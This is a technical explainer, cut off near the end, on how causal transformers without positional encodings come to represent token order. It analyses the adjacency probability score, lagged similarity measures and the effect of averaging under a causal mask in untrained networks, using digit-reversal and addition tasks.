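# How Transformers Represent Which Tokens Are Adjacent: Measurements Layer by Layer, Before and After Training on Algorithmic Tasks

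## What a transformer needs in order to know token order

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Earlier recurrent networks processed text one symbol at a time, computing each state from the previous one, so order was part of the computation. A transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its central operation, attention, is a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the model needs another source of information about order.

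In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small transformers to reverse strings of digits. For the prompt "rev(1234)=", the correct output is "4321". After the network outputs the 3, it has to output the 2, because 3 follows 2 in the prompt. What inside the network represents that order?

### From characters to hidden states

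A token is one unit of the sequence. In this task every character is a token, so the prompt has ten: r, e, v, the opening bracket, 1, 2, 3, 4, the closing bracket and the equals sign. A lookup table assigns each token a learned vector, called its embedding, so a 2 gets the same embedding wherever it appears. These embeddings form layer 0. Each later layer updates the vector at every position, and the vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Layer 1 is the output of the first attention block, layer 2 is the output of the second, and so on.

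Inside a block, an attention head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values under those weights:

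Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose, leaving aside the other tokens, that the query at the 3 has scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 with the keys at the 1, the 2 and the 3. The exponentials of those scores are about 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The output is a quarter of the value vector at the 1, plus a quarter of the one at the 2 and half of the one at the 3. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, run in parallel.

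The block adds this output to the hidden state. For example, a hidden state of (1, 0) with an update of (0.2, 0.5) becomes (1.2, 0.5). The running sum is called the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page traces to a post by Anthropic. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in range by shifting and scaling each vector to mean 0 and variance 1, so (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position.

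The last component is the causal mask. A network learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token during training, so the mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. At the 2 in "rev(1234)=", a head averages over r, e, v, the opening bracket, the 1 and the 2, but not the 3 or the 4.

### Why order disappears without the mask

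Without a mask or explicit position information, self-attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the output rows in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. If X is the matrix with one row per token and P is a matrix that reorders its rows, replacing X with PX reorders the queries, keys and values in the same way, so the table of scores S becomes PSPᵀ. Softmax acts on each row separately, so the table of weights A becomes PAPᵀ. Multiplying by the reordered values PV gives PAPᵀPV, which equals PAV because PᵀP is the identity. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states this as a theorem, SelfAttention(PX) = P · SelfAttention(X). The property extends to the whole network because, as *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out, every other operation in a transformer acts on one position at a time.

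A transformer with no information about token order cannot learn the reversal task. The prompts "rev(1234)=" and "rev(4321)=" contain the same tokens and both end in an equals sign, so the hidden state at the equals sign is identical for both at every layer. The network predicts the first digit of its answer from that hidden state, so it makes the same prediction for both prompts, although the correct digit is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024) makes the same argument for addition, where "123+456=" and "321+546=" have different answers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes the limitation in terms of formal languages. Such a network can recognise only permutation-invariant languages, which means that if it accepts a string, it accepts every reordering of that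 string.

### What the mask changes, and what one layer of it cannot do

Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that a model without recurrence or convolution must be given position information. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, calls that explanation incomplete because it leaves out the causal mask.

With the mask on, different positions average over different sets of tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) lists these sets for a sequence that opens with a start token: the start token alone, then the start token and y₁, then the start token, y₁ and y₂, and so on. The paper proves that masked attention is not equivariant by showing that if a token lies outside the set a position averages over, some reordering moves it inside and changes the average.

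This breaks the symmetry, but a single layer of masked attention still can't solve the task. Irie gives the example of the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In both, the last position in layer 1 has c as its query and averages over a, b and c, so its output is the same. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves this more generally: a one-layer transformer without position encodings predicts the same next token for any two prompts that contain the same tokens and end in the same one. Such a network can reach at most 6.2% accuracy on three-digit addition and 0.13% on five-digit addition. On reversal, it would give the same output for all 24 orderings of the digits 1 to 4, and that output would be right for at most one of them.

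A second layer can distinguish (a, b, c) from (b, a, c) at the last position, because the vectors it averages there are already masked averages from the first layer. In (a, b, c), the vector at a contains only a, while the vector at b contains both a and b. In (b, a, c), the vector at b contains only b, and the vector at a contains both. The last position therefore averages different vectors in the two cases, and its output can differ. Similarly, after layer 1 the hidden state at the 3 in the prompt contains a contribution from the 2, but the hidden state at the 2 contains none from the 3, so the 2 must have come first. The sets of tokens available at each position also determine adjacency, since the tokens available at the 3 are exactly those available at the 2, plus the 3 itself.

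The argument fails when all the tokens are identical. Attention weights sum to 1, so an average of identical vectors is that same vector. In each layer, a string of only 1s therefore has the same hidden state at every position, with or without a mask. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves for this kind of case that masking alone does not reveal position if the sequence has no distinctive start token or other position-dependent input. In practice, most sequences have one. Every reversal prompt, for example, begins with "rev(", which can serve as the start token.

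Results from trained networks support the theory. Zuo and Guerzhoy trained a six-layer network on three-digit addition and got 99.59% average accuracy with no position encoding, against 100% with one. Tsai and colleagues ran a control on German-to-English translation, using a network in which the decoder half has a mask and the encoder half does not. Removing the position encoding from the decoder's masked self-attention lowered the translation score from 34.71 to 34.49, while removing the encoding everywhere lowered the score to 14.47. Irie and co-workers had reported in 2019, before the large-model literature took up the subject around 2022, that masked language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers work well without position encodings.

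### Position encodings, and networks without them

Most transformers nevertheless receive position information explicitly. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) sorts the methods by where the information enters: the input vectors, the attention scores, or the geometry of the queries and keys.

- Sinusoidal absolute vectors: a fixed vector of sines and cosines of the position, at many different frequencies, added to the embedding at layer 0.
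- Learned absolute vectors: one trained vector for each position, also added at layer 0, with none available past the longest position in training.
- T5 bias, named after the language model that used it: a learned number for each distance between two tokens, added to their attention score.
- ALiBi, from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*: a fixed penalty on the attention score that grows in proportion to distance, at a different rate in each head.
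- Rotary encoding, or RoPE: a rotation of each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, which makes the score depend on position only through the distance between the two tokens.

NoPE is the name for a transformer with no explicit position encoding at all.

Where position information enters the network affects how order can be measured in hidden states. Absolute vectors go straight into the residual stream at layer 0, so the two 2s in "rev(1232)=" differ before any attention. The T5 bias, ALiBi and rotary encoding act only on the attention scores, and Press and colleagues note that the values, from which a head builds its output, receive no explicit position information. In a causal NoPE network, the two 2s start out identical, and any order information in their hidden states at layer 1 or later comes from the mask. This makes NoPE the cleanest setting for measuring how order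 information arises. It is also of practical interest, since *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso et al., 2026) describes a shift toward NoPE in the long-range attention layers of large models, including Kimi K3, which alternates these layers with layers of another type.

### Three meanings of "adjacent"

The statement that 3 follows 2 in "rev(1234)=" can describe three kinds of information. Absolute position is a token's index in the sequence. Here the 2 is token number 6 and the 3 is token number 7. Relative position is the distance between two tokens, which is 1 in this case. Neighbour identity is which token comes directly before or after the current one. The hidden state at the 3 would then contain something like "preceded by a 2", possibly without any information about where in the sequence this happens.

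Subtracting one token's index from another's gives the distance between them, but a network still has to carry out the subtraction, and sources differ on how easy that is. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoidal vectors because the vector for position p + k is a linear function of the vector for position p, which they hoped would make it easy to learn attention by relative position. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) says that added vectors make absolute position and rough closeness easy to use, but other relative patterns hard. Knowing which tokens are neighbours is not always enough either, because digits can repeat. In "rev(2323)=", one 2 follows the bracket and the other follows a 3, so after outputting a 2, the rule "output whatever stood before the last digit" gives no unique answer unless something also tells the two 2s apart. The longest prompts that Zuo and colleagues used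 have 16 digits, so some must repeat, since there are only ten different digits.

No common measurement detects all three of absolute position, relative position and the identity of the neighbouring token. Comparing hidden states can show that nearby positions resemble each other more than distant ones do (the adjacency pattern). This is information about relative position, but it doesn't identify the neighbouring token. A probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a frozen network's hidden states, tests for absolute position if the property is the token's index. A previous-token head, which puts high attention weight on the directly preceding position, indicates a route by which information about the neighbour's identity can reach the current position. A network can fail one of these tests and pass another. For example, Dawes and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes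 could not recover absolute position from models that mix NoPE layers with local ones, and then show that such models do encode relative position.

### Algorithmic tasks and untrained networks

An algorithmic task is one whose answer a short program can compute exactly from the input, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers. Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring how a network represents order because the words themselves hint at their positions. For example, "Once upon a" is likely to be at the start of a story, and a probe could exploit that without using the network's position information. Random digits contain no such hints. The experimenter can also choose which orderings occur in training and which in testing. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) describe this advantage in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* as "complete control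 over the train-test distribution".

The networks can also be small. The standard one in the experiments by Zuo and colleagues has six layers and 10.6 million parameters. A training run took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, which makes it practical to repeat each configuration with five random seeds. However, Zuo and colleagues warn that their observations may not carry over to other architectures and datasets, and a six-layer network that only reverses digits is very different from a language model.

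A trained network that reverses sequences accurately must contain order information, but its accuracy doesn't show where that information came from. Researchers therefore also need to measure untrained networks, which still have their random starting weights. The mask, the averaging and the residual stream are present from the beginning, so they may provide some order information before any learning. Zuo and colleagues found the adjacency pattern after the first attention layer in both untrained and trained networks. Dawes and colleagues found a recency bias in language models before training, here meaning that hidden states closer together were more similar. Finding either pattern in a trained network is therefore not by itself evidence that training produced it. Researchers have to compare the same architecture at the same layer before and after training, and attribute only the difference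 to learning.

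## Scoring adjacency from the similarity of hidden states

In the standard network of Zuo and colleagues, a hidden state consists of 384 numbers, too many to inspect directly. It is easier to compare the hidden states at two positions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

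A self-cosine-similarity matrix contains the cosine similarity between the hidden states at every pair of positions in a sequence, with entry C_ki giving the value for positions k and i. The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal entries are all 1 because each is a vector's similarity to itself. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, drew such matrices for the position vectors that several language models add at layer 0. Zuo and colleagues drew them for the hidden states at each layer. The adjacency pattern appears as high values near the diagonal and lower values further away.

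### The adjacency probability score

To put a number on the pattern, Zuo and colleagues defined the adjacency probability score. For a given row k, take every pair of earlier positions i and j, where i is further back than j. The pair is in order if the hidden state at k is less similar to the one at i than to the one at j:

C_ki < C_kj, where i < j < k

A row's score is the fraction of its pairs that are in order, and the matrix's score is the average over rows. If there are no ties, a row score s is related to Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, by τ = 2s − 1.

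Here is an invented matrix for five tokens, without the mirror-image half:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | | | |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Rows 1 and 2 have no pairs of earlier positions, so they don't count toward the average. Row 3 has one pair, which is in order (0.2 is less than 0.5), so it scores 1. Row 4 has three pairs, and only positions 1 and 2 are out of order (0.3 against 0.2), so it scores 2/3. Row 5 has six pairs, and only positions 2 and 3 are out of order (0.3 against 0.2), so it scores 5/6. The average of 1, 2/3 and 5/6 is 0.83.

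This average weights every row equally, however many pairs the row contains. Pooling the pairs would give 8 out of 10, or 0.80. In a 22-token prompt, the single pair in row 3 counts as much as all 210 pairs in row 22.

The score ignores entries above the diagonal because of the causal mask. The hidden state at position k depends only on the first k tokens, so row k up to the diagonal would be the same if the prompt ended there. By symmetry, the values above the diagonal also appear below it, but they are used in different comparisons. For example, the score tests whether position 5 is more similar to position 4 than to position 1, but not whether position 1 is more similar to position 2 than to position 5.

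### The chance level, and whether the diagonal counts

If similarity is unrelated to distance, a pair is as likely to be in order as out of order, so the expected score is 0.5. Zuo and colleagues report about 0.5 for random matrices. In an untrained network, the layer-0 scores had a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across 256 prompts from an indexing task, which involves finding where a digit first occurs in a string.

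A chance level of 0.5 requires leaving out the diagonal entry, but the paper's definition appears to include it. The definition lists k entries for row k, from C_k1 to C_kk, and divides by k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs among k entries. The diagonal entry is 1, so the k − 1 pairs that contain it are in order unless another hidden state points in exactly the same direction. On average, half of the other (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 pairs are in order. The expected score for row k is therefore

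[(k − 1) + (k − 1)(k − 2)/4] / [k(k − 1)/2] = 0.5 + 1/k

In the five-token example, rows 2 to 5 score 1, 1, 5/6 and 9/10 when the diagonal is included, which raises the average from 0.83 to 0.93. For random hidden states, the expected average would be 0.73 on a nine-token addition prompt and 0.63 on a 22-token reversal prompt.

Layer 0 of an untrained NoPE network is a good place to check this because it contains only random token embeddings. Zuo and colleagues measured scores of 0.47 for addition and 0.49 for reversal there, well below the values the diagonal would produce.

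Ties explain only a little of the difference. Two 2s in the same prompt have identical hidden states at layer 0, so any later position is equally similar to both. Because the definition requires a strict inequality, a tied pair counts as 0 instead of the 0.5 it would otherwise average. One in ten pairs of random digits is a tie, and pairs of digits make up about a third of the comparisons in a reversal prompt with 16 digits. Ties therefore lower the expected score by about 0.02, to 0.48 without the diagonal and 0.61 with it. The measured score of 0.49 fits only the value without the diagonal.

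A network with unmasked attention and a learned vector for each position offers a second check, because the position vectors prevent ties. Zuo and colleagues report 14 scores for such a network on one 20-token prompt, one for each layer from 0 to 6 before and after training. The scores range from 0.43 to 0.57 and average 0.50, whereas chance would be 0.64 if the diagonal were counted.

So the paper's text implies that the diagonal counts, but its numbers fit a calculation that leaves the diagonal out. The text also says that the score can be zero only if all the hidden states are the same, which again is true only if the diagonal counts. Without the diagonal, differing hidden states could also score zero if they shared a component that shrank from each position to the next and were otherwise at right angles to each other, because every other position would then be most similar to the first.

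Including the diagonal barely changes the score of a well-ordered layer. It adds (2/k)(1 − s) to a row score of s, which is less than 0.005 for a score of 0.95 in row 22. But when scores are near chance, including the diagonal can make a random layer look partly ordered.

### What a ranking leaves out

The score depends only on the order of the similarities, not their size. Cosines of 0.997, 0.998 and 0.999 at three successive positions score 1.0, as do cosines of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In several layers of the unmasked network, the scores stay near 0.5 even though all the cosines are close to 1. Dawes and colleagues point out that Zuo and colleagues studied sequences of only about 30 tokens. In longer sequences, the differences between nearby positions may become too small to be useful, and the score would not reflect this.

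Despite its name, the score depends very little on immediate neighbours. Only 20 of the 210 pairs in row 22 include position 21. If position 21 were the least similar of all the earlier positions and the others were in perfect order, the row would still score 190/210, or 0.90. A high score therefore shows that similarity generally falls with distance, but not that the network singles out the adjacent token.

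Hidden states can contain position information even when the score is near 0.5. Layer 0 of the unmasked network includes its position vectors, yet nearby positions don't have more similar hidden states there. Wang and Chen found a related mismatch between how similar the position vectors of nearby positions are and how well a linear regression recovers positions from those vectors. The similarity of sinusoidal vectors rises and falls periodically with distance, so closer positions don't always have more similar vectors, yet the regression recovered every position without error. BERT, a language model without a causal mask, learns similar vectors for nearby positions, but the regression was off by an average of 34 positions out of 512.

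### Measures that keep the size of the difference

Dawes and colleagues start from the average cosine similarity between hidden states that are d positions apart. The distance d is called the lag:

c(d) = average of cos(xᵢ, xᵢ₋d) over positions i and over sequences

In the five-token matrix, c(1) is 0.45, the average of the four entries next to the diagonal. The other values are c(2) = 0.20, c(3) = 0.30 and c(4) = 0.10. The similarity floor is c(L), the similarity that remains at a distant reference lag L, and the recency gap is c(1) − c(L). With L = 4, the floor is 0.10 and the gap is 0.35.

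In such a short sequence, c(4) comes from a single pair of positions, and only late positions can be compared at long lags. Dawes and colleagues set L to 4,096 and used 48 sequences of 8,192 tokens. They measured every lag from the same 3,840 late positions in each sequence, so each value of c(d) is an average over 184,320 pairs.

Two layers can have the same adjacency score and very different gaps, as in this invented example with five tokens:

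| | c(1) | c(2) | c(3) | c(4) | Adjacency score | Recency gap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Layer B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Suppose the cosine between two hidden states depends only on the lag between their tokens, and every hidden state in layer A has length 1. Layer B then adds the same vector to all of them, at right angles to them and three times as long. This raises the dot product of any two hidden states by 9 and the squared length of each from 1 to 10, so a cosine of c becomes (9 + c)/10. Pairs of tokens keep the same ranking by cosine, but the differences between their cosines shrink to a tenth of what they were. Dawes and colleagues derive a general version of this result, in which a larger shared average vector raises the lowest cosine and reduces the differences between cosines.

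A layer with a small gap can contain as much order information as one with a larger gap, since subtracting the shared vector from layer B would recover layer A exactly. The gap also uses only two lags, so it is the same whether similarity falls steadily or drops at once and then stays flat. Dawes and colleagues therefore also plot the whole curve of c(d).

Averaging over positions can also hide variation between them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured trained language models on ordinary text and found that similarity at a fixed lag differed noticeably between early and late positions. The adjacency score has less of this problem because each of its comparisons starts from a single position k. To address it in untrained networks, Dawes and colleagues split the 3,840 positions into four groups and plot each separately.

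### What an attention head can read

Cosine similarity gives every component of the vectors equal weight and compares each one only with itself. The lagged cross-moment matrix keeps all the combinations:

G(d) = average of xᵢ xᵢ₋dᵀ, with each hidden state scaled to length 1

The entry in row a and column b is the average product of component a at the current position and component b at the position d steps earlier. The diagonal entries sum to c(d).

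An attention head scores two positions as xᵢᵀ M xᵢ₋d, where M combines the head's query and key matrices with the usual scaling. The average score at lag d is the sum of the entries of G(d), each multiplied by the corresponding entry of M. For this calculation, Dawes and colleagues compute G from the head's actual inputs, without rescaling them to length 1. Cosine similarity is the special case in which the inputs are rescaled and M is the identity matrix.

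Because of this, a head can use order information that cosine similarity misses. Suppose the hidden states cycle through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), turning by a quarter circle at each step. Neighbouring vectors are at right angles, so c(1) is 0, although each vector determines the next. G(1) has zeros on its diagonal but −0.5 and 0.5 off it. If M turns vectors by a quarter circle, the head's score is 1 for the preceding position, 0 for the position two steps back and −1 for the position three steps back.

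A strong adjacency pattern in the hidden states has no effect on a head's attention scores if M does not align with it. In an untrained network, the query and key matrices are random and M is zero on average, so Dawes and colleagues expect no consistent recency bias in the attention scores until training has aligned the two matrices. A high adjacency score or a large recency gap therefore shows that the hidden states contain a pattern, but not that the network uses it.

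### Similarity that comes from content

Similarity can also fall with distance because nearby tokens have related content. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a transformer on artificial 32-token sequences generated by a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol at the bottom of the tree governs only two tokens, and symbols near the top govern long stretches. Their measure was similar to c(d), except that they first subtracted the average hidden state, which at layer 0 removes any position vectors.

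In layer 4, similarity fell in steps as the lag grew. The steps matched the ends of the stretches that the hidden symbols governed, and these symbols' persistence accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured similarity. In ordinary text, a topic that lasts several sentences could have a similar effect. As a control, Dawes and colleagues repeated their measurements on random tokens.

Prompts made of random digits avoid most of this problem, but their fixed characters can still affect the score. If the digits' embeddings in a reversal prompt resemble one another more than they resemble those of the four opening characters, "rev(", each digit will be more similar to the digits before it than to those more distant characters. For the tenth digit, this alone would raise the expected row score from 0.5 to about 0.73, ignoring ties. The increase could occur even at layer 0 of a NoPE network, where the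 hidden states contain no position information.

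## Why an untrained causal network already shows the adjacency pattern

In the untrained NoPE networks of Zuo and colleagues, the adjacency score is close to chance at layer 0 but rises to between 0.97 and 0.99 at layer 1 on all four of their tasks. The weights are still random, so the pattern must come from the architecture, mostly from averaging under a causal mask.

### Attention with random weights

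In an untrained network, queries and keys come from random matrices, so an attention score is as likely to be negative as positive. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores vary little because networks start with small weights. Softmax turns a row of scores near 0 into nearly equal attention weights.

A short calculation shows how close to equal the attention weights are. Suppose the hidden states entering attention have d components, each with a variance of 1 after layer normalisation, and the entries of the query and key matrices start with a standard deviation of σ. Each component of a query or key then has a variance of dσ², and the scores have a standard deviation of dσ². In the standard network of Zuo and colleagues, d is 384 and σ is 0.02, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Scores one standard deviation below and above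 zero have exponentials of 0.86 and 1.16. At position 10, where equal weights would be 0.1, about two thirds of the weights therefore lie between 0.085 and 0.115.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses the limiting case, in which position i gives itself and each earlier position a weight of exactly 1/i.

### Averages that share their terms

Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the value vectors at successive positions. With equal weights, the attention output at position i is their running average:

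yᵢ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vᵢ) / i

The value vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, because random vectors with many components almost always are. With 384 components, the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is typically within about 0.05 of zero. We treat the value vectors as exactly orthogonal, with length 1, and compare position i with an earlier position j.

The two averages have the first j value vectors in common. Each of these has a weight of 1/i in one average and 1/j in the other, so it adds 1/(ij) to the dot product. There are j of them, and the total is 1/i. The average at position i contains i vectors at right angles, each with length 1/i, so its squared length is i × 1/i², or 1/i. Its length is 1/√i, and the length at position j is 1/√j. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

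cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) = (1/i) / (1/√i × 1/√j) = √(j/i)

In "rev(1234)=", the 3 is at position 7. According to the formula, its attention output has a cosine of 0.93 with the output at the 2, 0.85 with the output at the 1 and 0.38 with the output at the opening r. In every row, similarity rises with each step toward the diagonal, so the adjacency score is 1.

The dot product on its own would show no such order, since it is 1/i for every earlier position. Position 7 has six value vectors in common with position 6 and only one in common with position 1, but position 1 puts all its weight on that one vector. The cosines differ only because an average over more vectors is shorter. The output has a length of 1 at position 1 and 0.41 at position 6. (This shrinkage could also carry position information by itself, which is a separate hypothesis.)

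### How the pattern fades in long sequences

The formula depends on the ratio of the two positions, so the same lag has very different effects early and late in a sequence:

| Lag | Cosine at position 20 | Cosine at position 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.9995 |
| 5 | 0.866 | 0.9975 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.9950 |

In an example from Dawes and colleagues, a lag of 10 is easy to detect at position 20, because half of the vectors in the average there are missing from the average at position 10. The same lag is almost undetectable at position 1,000, because the output there shares 99% of its terms with the output ten positions earlier. Dawes and colleagues also measured the outputs of the first attention block in untrained networks, on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. At late positions, the outputs of ordinary causal attention were so similar that most distances were impossible to tell apart.

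The adjacency score does not reflect this fading, because √(j/i) rises with j in a row of any length. In this idealised case, the score is 1 at both position 20 and position 1,000.

An adjacency score of 1 also doesn't show what kind of position information the hidden states contain. A cosine of 0.71 means a lag of 10 at position 20 but a lag of 500 at position 1,000, so a network could convert the cosine into a distance only if it also had information about its position in the sequence. If the cosine were instead 0.9 to the power of the lag at every position, it would encode relative position by itself, and the adjacency score would still be 1.

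The formula equals √j times 1/√i. Within a row, i is fixed, so ranking the earlier positions by similarity ranks them by √j, and therefore by absolute position. Ranking them by how close they are to i gives the same order, so the score can't distinguish similarity that depends on absolute position from similarity that depends on distance.

### From the attention output to the hidden state

The attention output is only part of the hidden state at layer 1. The residual connection adds the token's own embedding, which is nearly at right angles to those of other tokens. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that a single value vector, by the time it reaches the residual stream, has length g. The cosine becomes

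(g²/i) / √((1 + g²/i)(1 + g²/j))

Only the last factor depends on j, and it falls as j grows, so the cosine still rises toward the diagonal. But all the cosines are now lower, because each hidden state contains something the others lack.

How much lower the cosines are depends on g. If the entries of every matrix in Zuo and colleagues' network start with a standard deviation of 0.02, g is about 7.7. Position 20 then has a cosine of 0.73 with position 19 (instead of 0.97), 0.57 with position 10 (instead of 0.71) and 0.19 with position 1 (instead of 0.22). With a much smaller g, the differences between positions would be as small as the chance similarities between random embeddings, and the score would drop.

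The feed-forward network comes next. Dawes and colleagues show that a wide one with random weights turns a cosine similarity of p into an average of 1, p, p², p³ and so on, weighted by nonnegative coefficients. For cosines of 0 or more, this average never falls as p rises, so the positions keep their ranking, although the gaps between their cosines change.

Because of the constant term in that average, even unrelated inputs produce somewhat similar outputs. Li and colleagues prove that if the feed-forward network uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, its outputs for two independent random vectors have an expected cosine of 1/π, or 0.32. Their proof leaves out layer normalisation and the residual connection, which weaken the effect but don't remove it. In an untrained 12-layer network, they found that the final hidden states at the last position of different random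 sequences had an average cosine of 0.46. This fell to 0.25 without the attention layers and to practically 0 without the feed-forward layers. Untrained feed-forward layers therefore push all hidden states toward a common direction, and attention strengthens the effect.

A common direction packs the similarities closer together in later layers. If any two value vectors have a cosine of a instead of 0, averaging gives

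cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) = √( (a + (1 − a)/i) / (a + (1 − a)/j) )

With a = 0.32, the cosine between positions 20 and 10 is 0.95 instead of 0.71, but the ranking is unchanged. Repeated digits have a similar effect at layer 1, because two 2s have identical value vectors there.

### The simulation and proof by Zuo and colleagues

Zuo and colleagues support the averaging explanation with a simulation and a proof. In the simulation, they used random 128-component vectors as the values and random coefficients as the attention weights. They took weighted sums of the first four, five and six vectors to imitate the attention outputs at positions 4, 5 and 6, then checked whether outputs 4 and 6 were each closer to output 5 than to each other. They ran 10,000 trials at each of six standard deviations, from 0.001 to 100.

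With equal weights, the formula √(j/i) gives a cosine of 0.89 between outputs 4 and 5, 0.91 between outputs 5 and 6, and 0.82 between outputs 4 and 6. The differences Zuo and colleagues tested should therefore be about 0.08 and 0.10. In the simulation, both differences were reliably positive only when the standard deviation was small. This fits the explanation if the standard deviation applies to the scores before softmax. Multiplying all the coefficients or all the vectors by the same number would leave every cosine unchanged, so the standard deviation can matter only if it changes how unequal the weights are.

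Their proof also assumes nearly orthogonal vectors. It takes a position with attention weights αₘ on the tokens up to that point and compares it with two later positions, one directly after the other, whose weights are βₘ and β′ₘ. The difference between the two dot products is approximately proportional to

Σ αₘ(βₘ − β′ₘ)

where the sum runs over the tokens that all three positions can attend to. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the difference is positive, so the earlier position is more similar to the nearer of the two.

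That last step needs an unstated assumption: the attention weights on old tokens get smaller as the context grows. Equal weights satisfy it, since 1/i is greater than 1/(i + 1), but softmax alone does not guarantee it. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5) at position 2, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at position 3 and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) at position 4. The dot product of position 2 with position 3 is then 0.33, but with position 4 it is 0.40, because position 4 attends strongly to the first token. A trained head could easily have such attention weights. The proof therefore holds for untrained networks with small weights, but not in general.

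The proof also compares one position with two later ones, while the adjacency score compares one position with two earlier ones. With equal attention weights, a position has the same dot product with every earlier position, so comparing dot products, as the proof does, would show no difference between them. The order within the rows that the score uses appears only after dividing the dot products by the vectors' lengths.

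### Changing the starting weights

If the pattern depends on nearly equal attention weights, it should disappear when the starting weights are large enough to make attention uneven. Zuo and colleagues tested this on reversal prompts with untrained six-layer networks. Their default starting weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. These are the adjacency scores, averaged over 256 prompts, when they changed one of the two:

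| Starting weights | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Mean 4 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mean 8 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The failure at σ = 0.2 follows from the calculation of dσ². Scores scale with σ², so making the initial weights ten times larger makes the scores a hundred times larger, and their standard deviation is about 15 instead of 0.15. A gap of 8 between a row's two highest scores would then not be unusual, and it makes one attention weight about 3,000 times the other. Each head in effect copies a single value vector, so the outputs no longer get shorter as the context grows, and nearby positions no longer have a reason to have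 higher cosines. Reducing σ from 0.02 to 0.002 makes almost no difference, because the attention weights are already nearly equal at 0.02.

The mean matters less. At a mean of 8, the pattern still forms at layer 1 but breaks at layer 2. Zuo and colleagues suggest that a large mean leaves the first layer intact but makes the variance large after it, which would disrupt the averaging in later layers, but they did not test this. They write that the later layers lose the pattern at a mean of 4, but in their scores this happens at 8. Neither value is close to the means normally used to start training.

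### Taking the mask away

Zuo and colleagues say the pattern is unique to causal attention. Their evidence is the network with unmasked attention whose scores stay near 0.5 in every layer, before and after training.

The averaging argument predicts this result for an untrained network. Without a mask, every position averages all the value vectors in the sequence, so with equal weights the attention output is the same at every position. Adding this shared vector to each token's embedding makes all the hidden states more alike without making neighbours any more alike than distant tokens. The cosines in that network can therefore be close to 1 while the score stays at chance.

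The control experiment is weak, however. It covers a single prompt, and its network differs from the causal ones both in lacking a mask and in having a learned vector for each position. Zuo and colleagues added these vectors so that training would converge, a precaution consistent with the poor results of BERT-style language models trained without position encodings. Before training, the vectors are random and unordered, so they have little effect on the comparison. After training, they can have any arrangement, so a low score might be due to the vectors as much as to the missing mask. An untrained network with neither a mask nor position vectors would have been a cleaner comparison, and it could omit the vectors since it doesn't have to converge.

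"Unique" is also too strong. Averaging over a sliding window of recent tokens makes neighbours similar as well, because neighbouring windows overlap.

### Why the first token comes to dominate

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that stacked layers of causal attention favour the earliest tokens, not the most recent ones, which seems to contradict all this.

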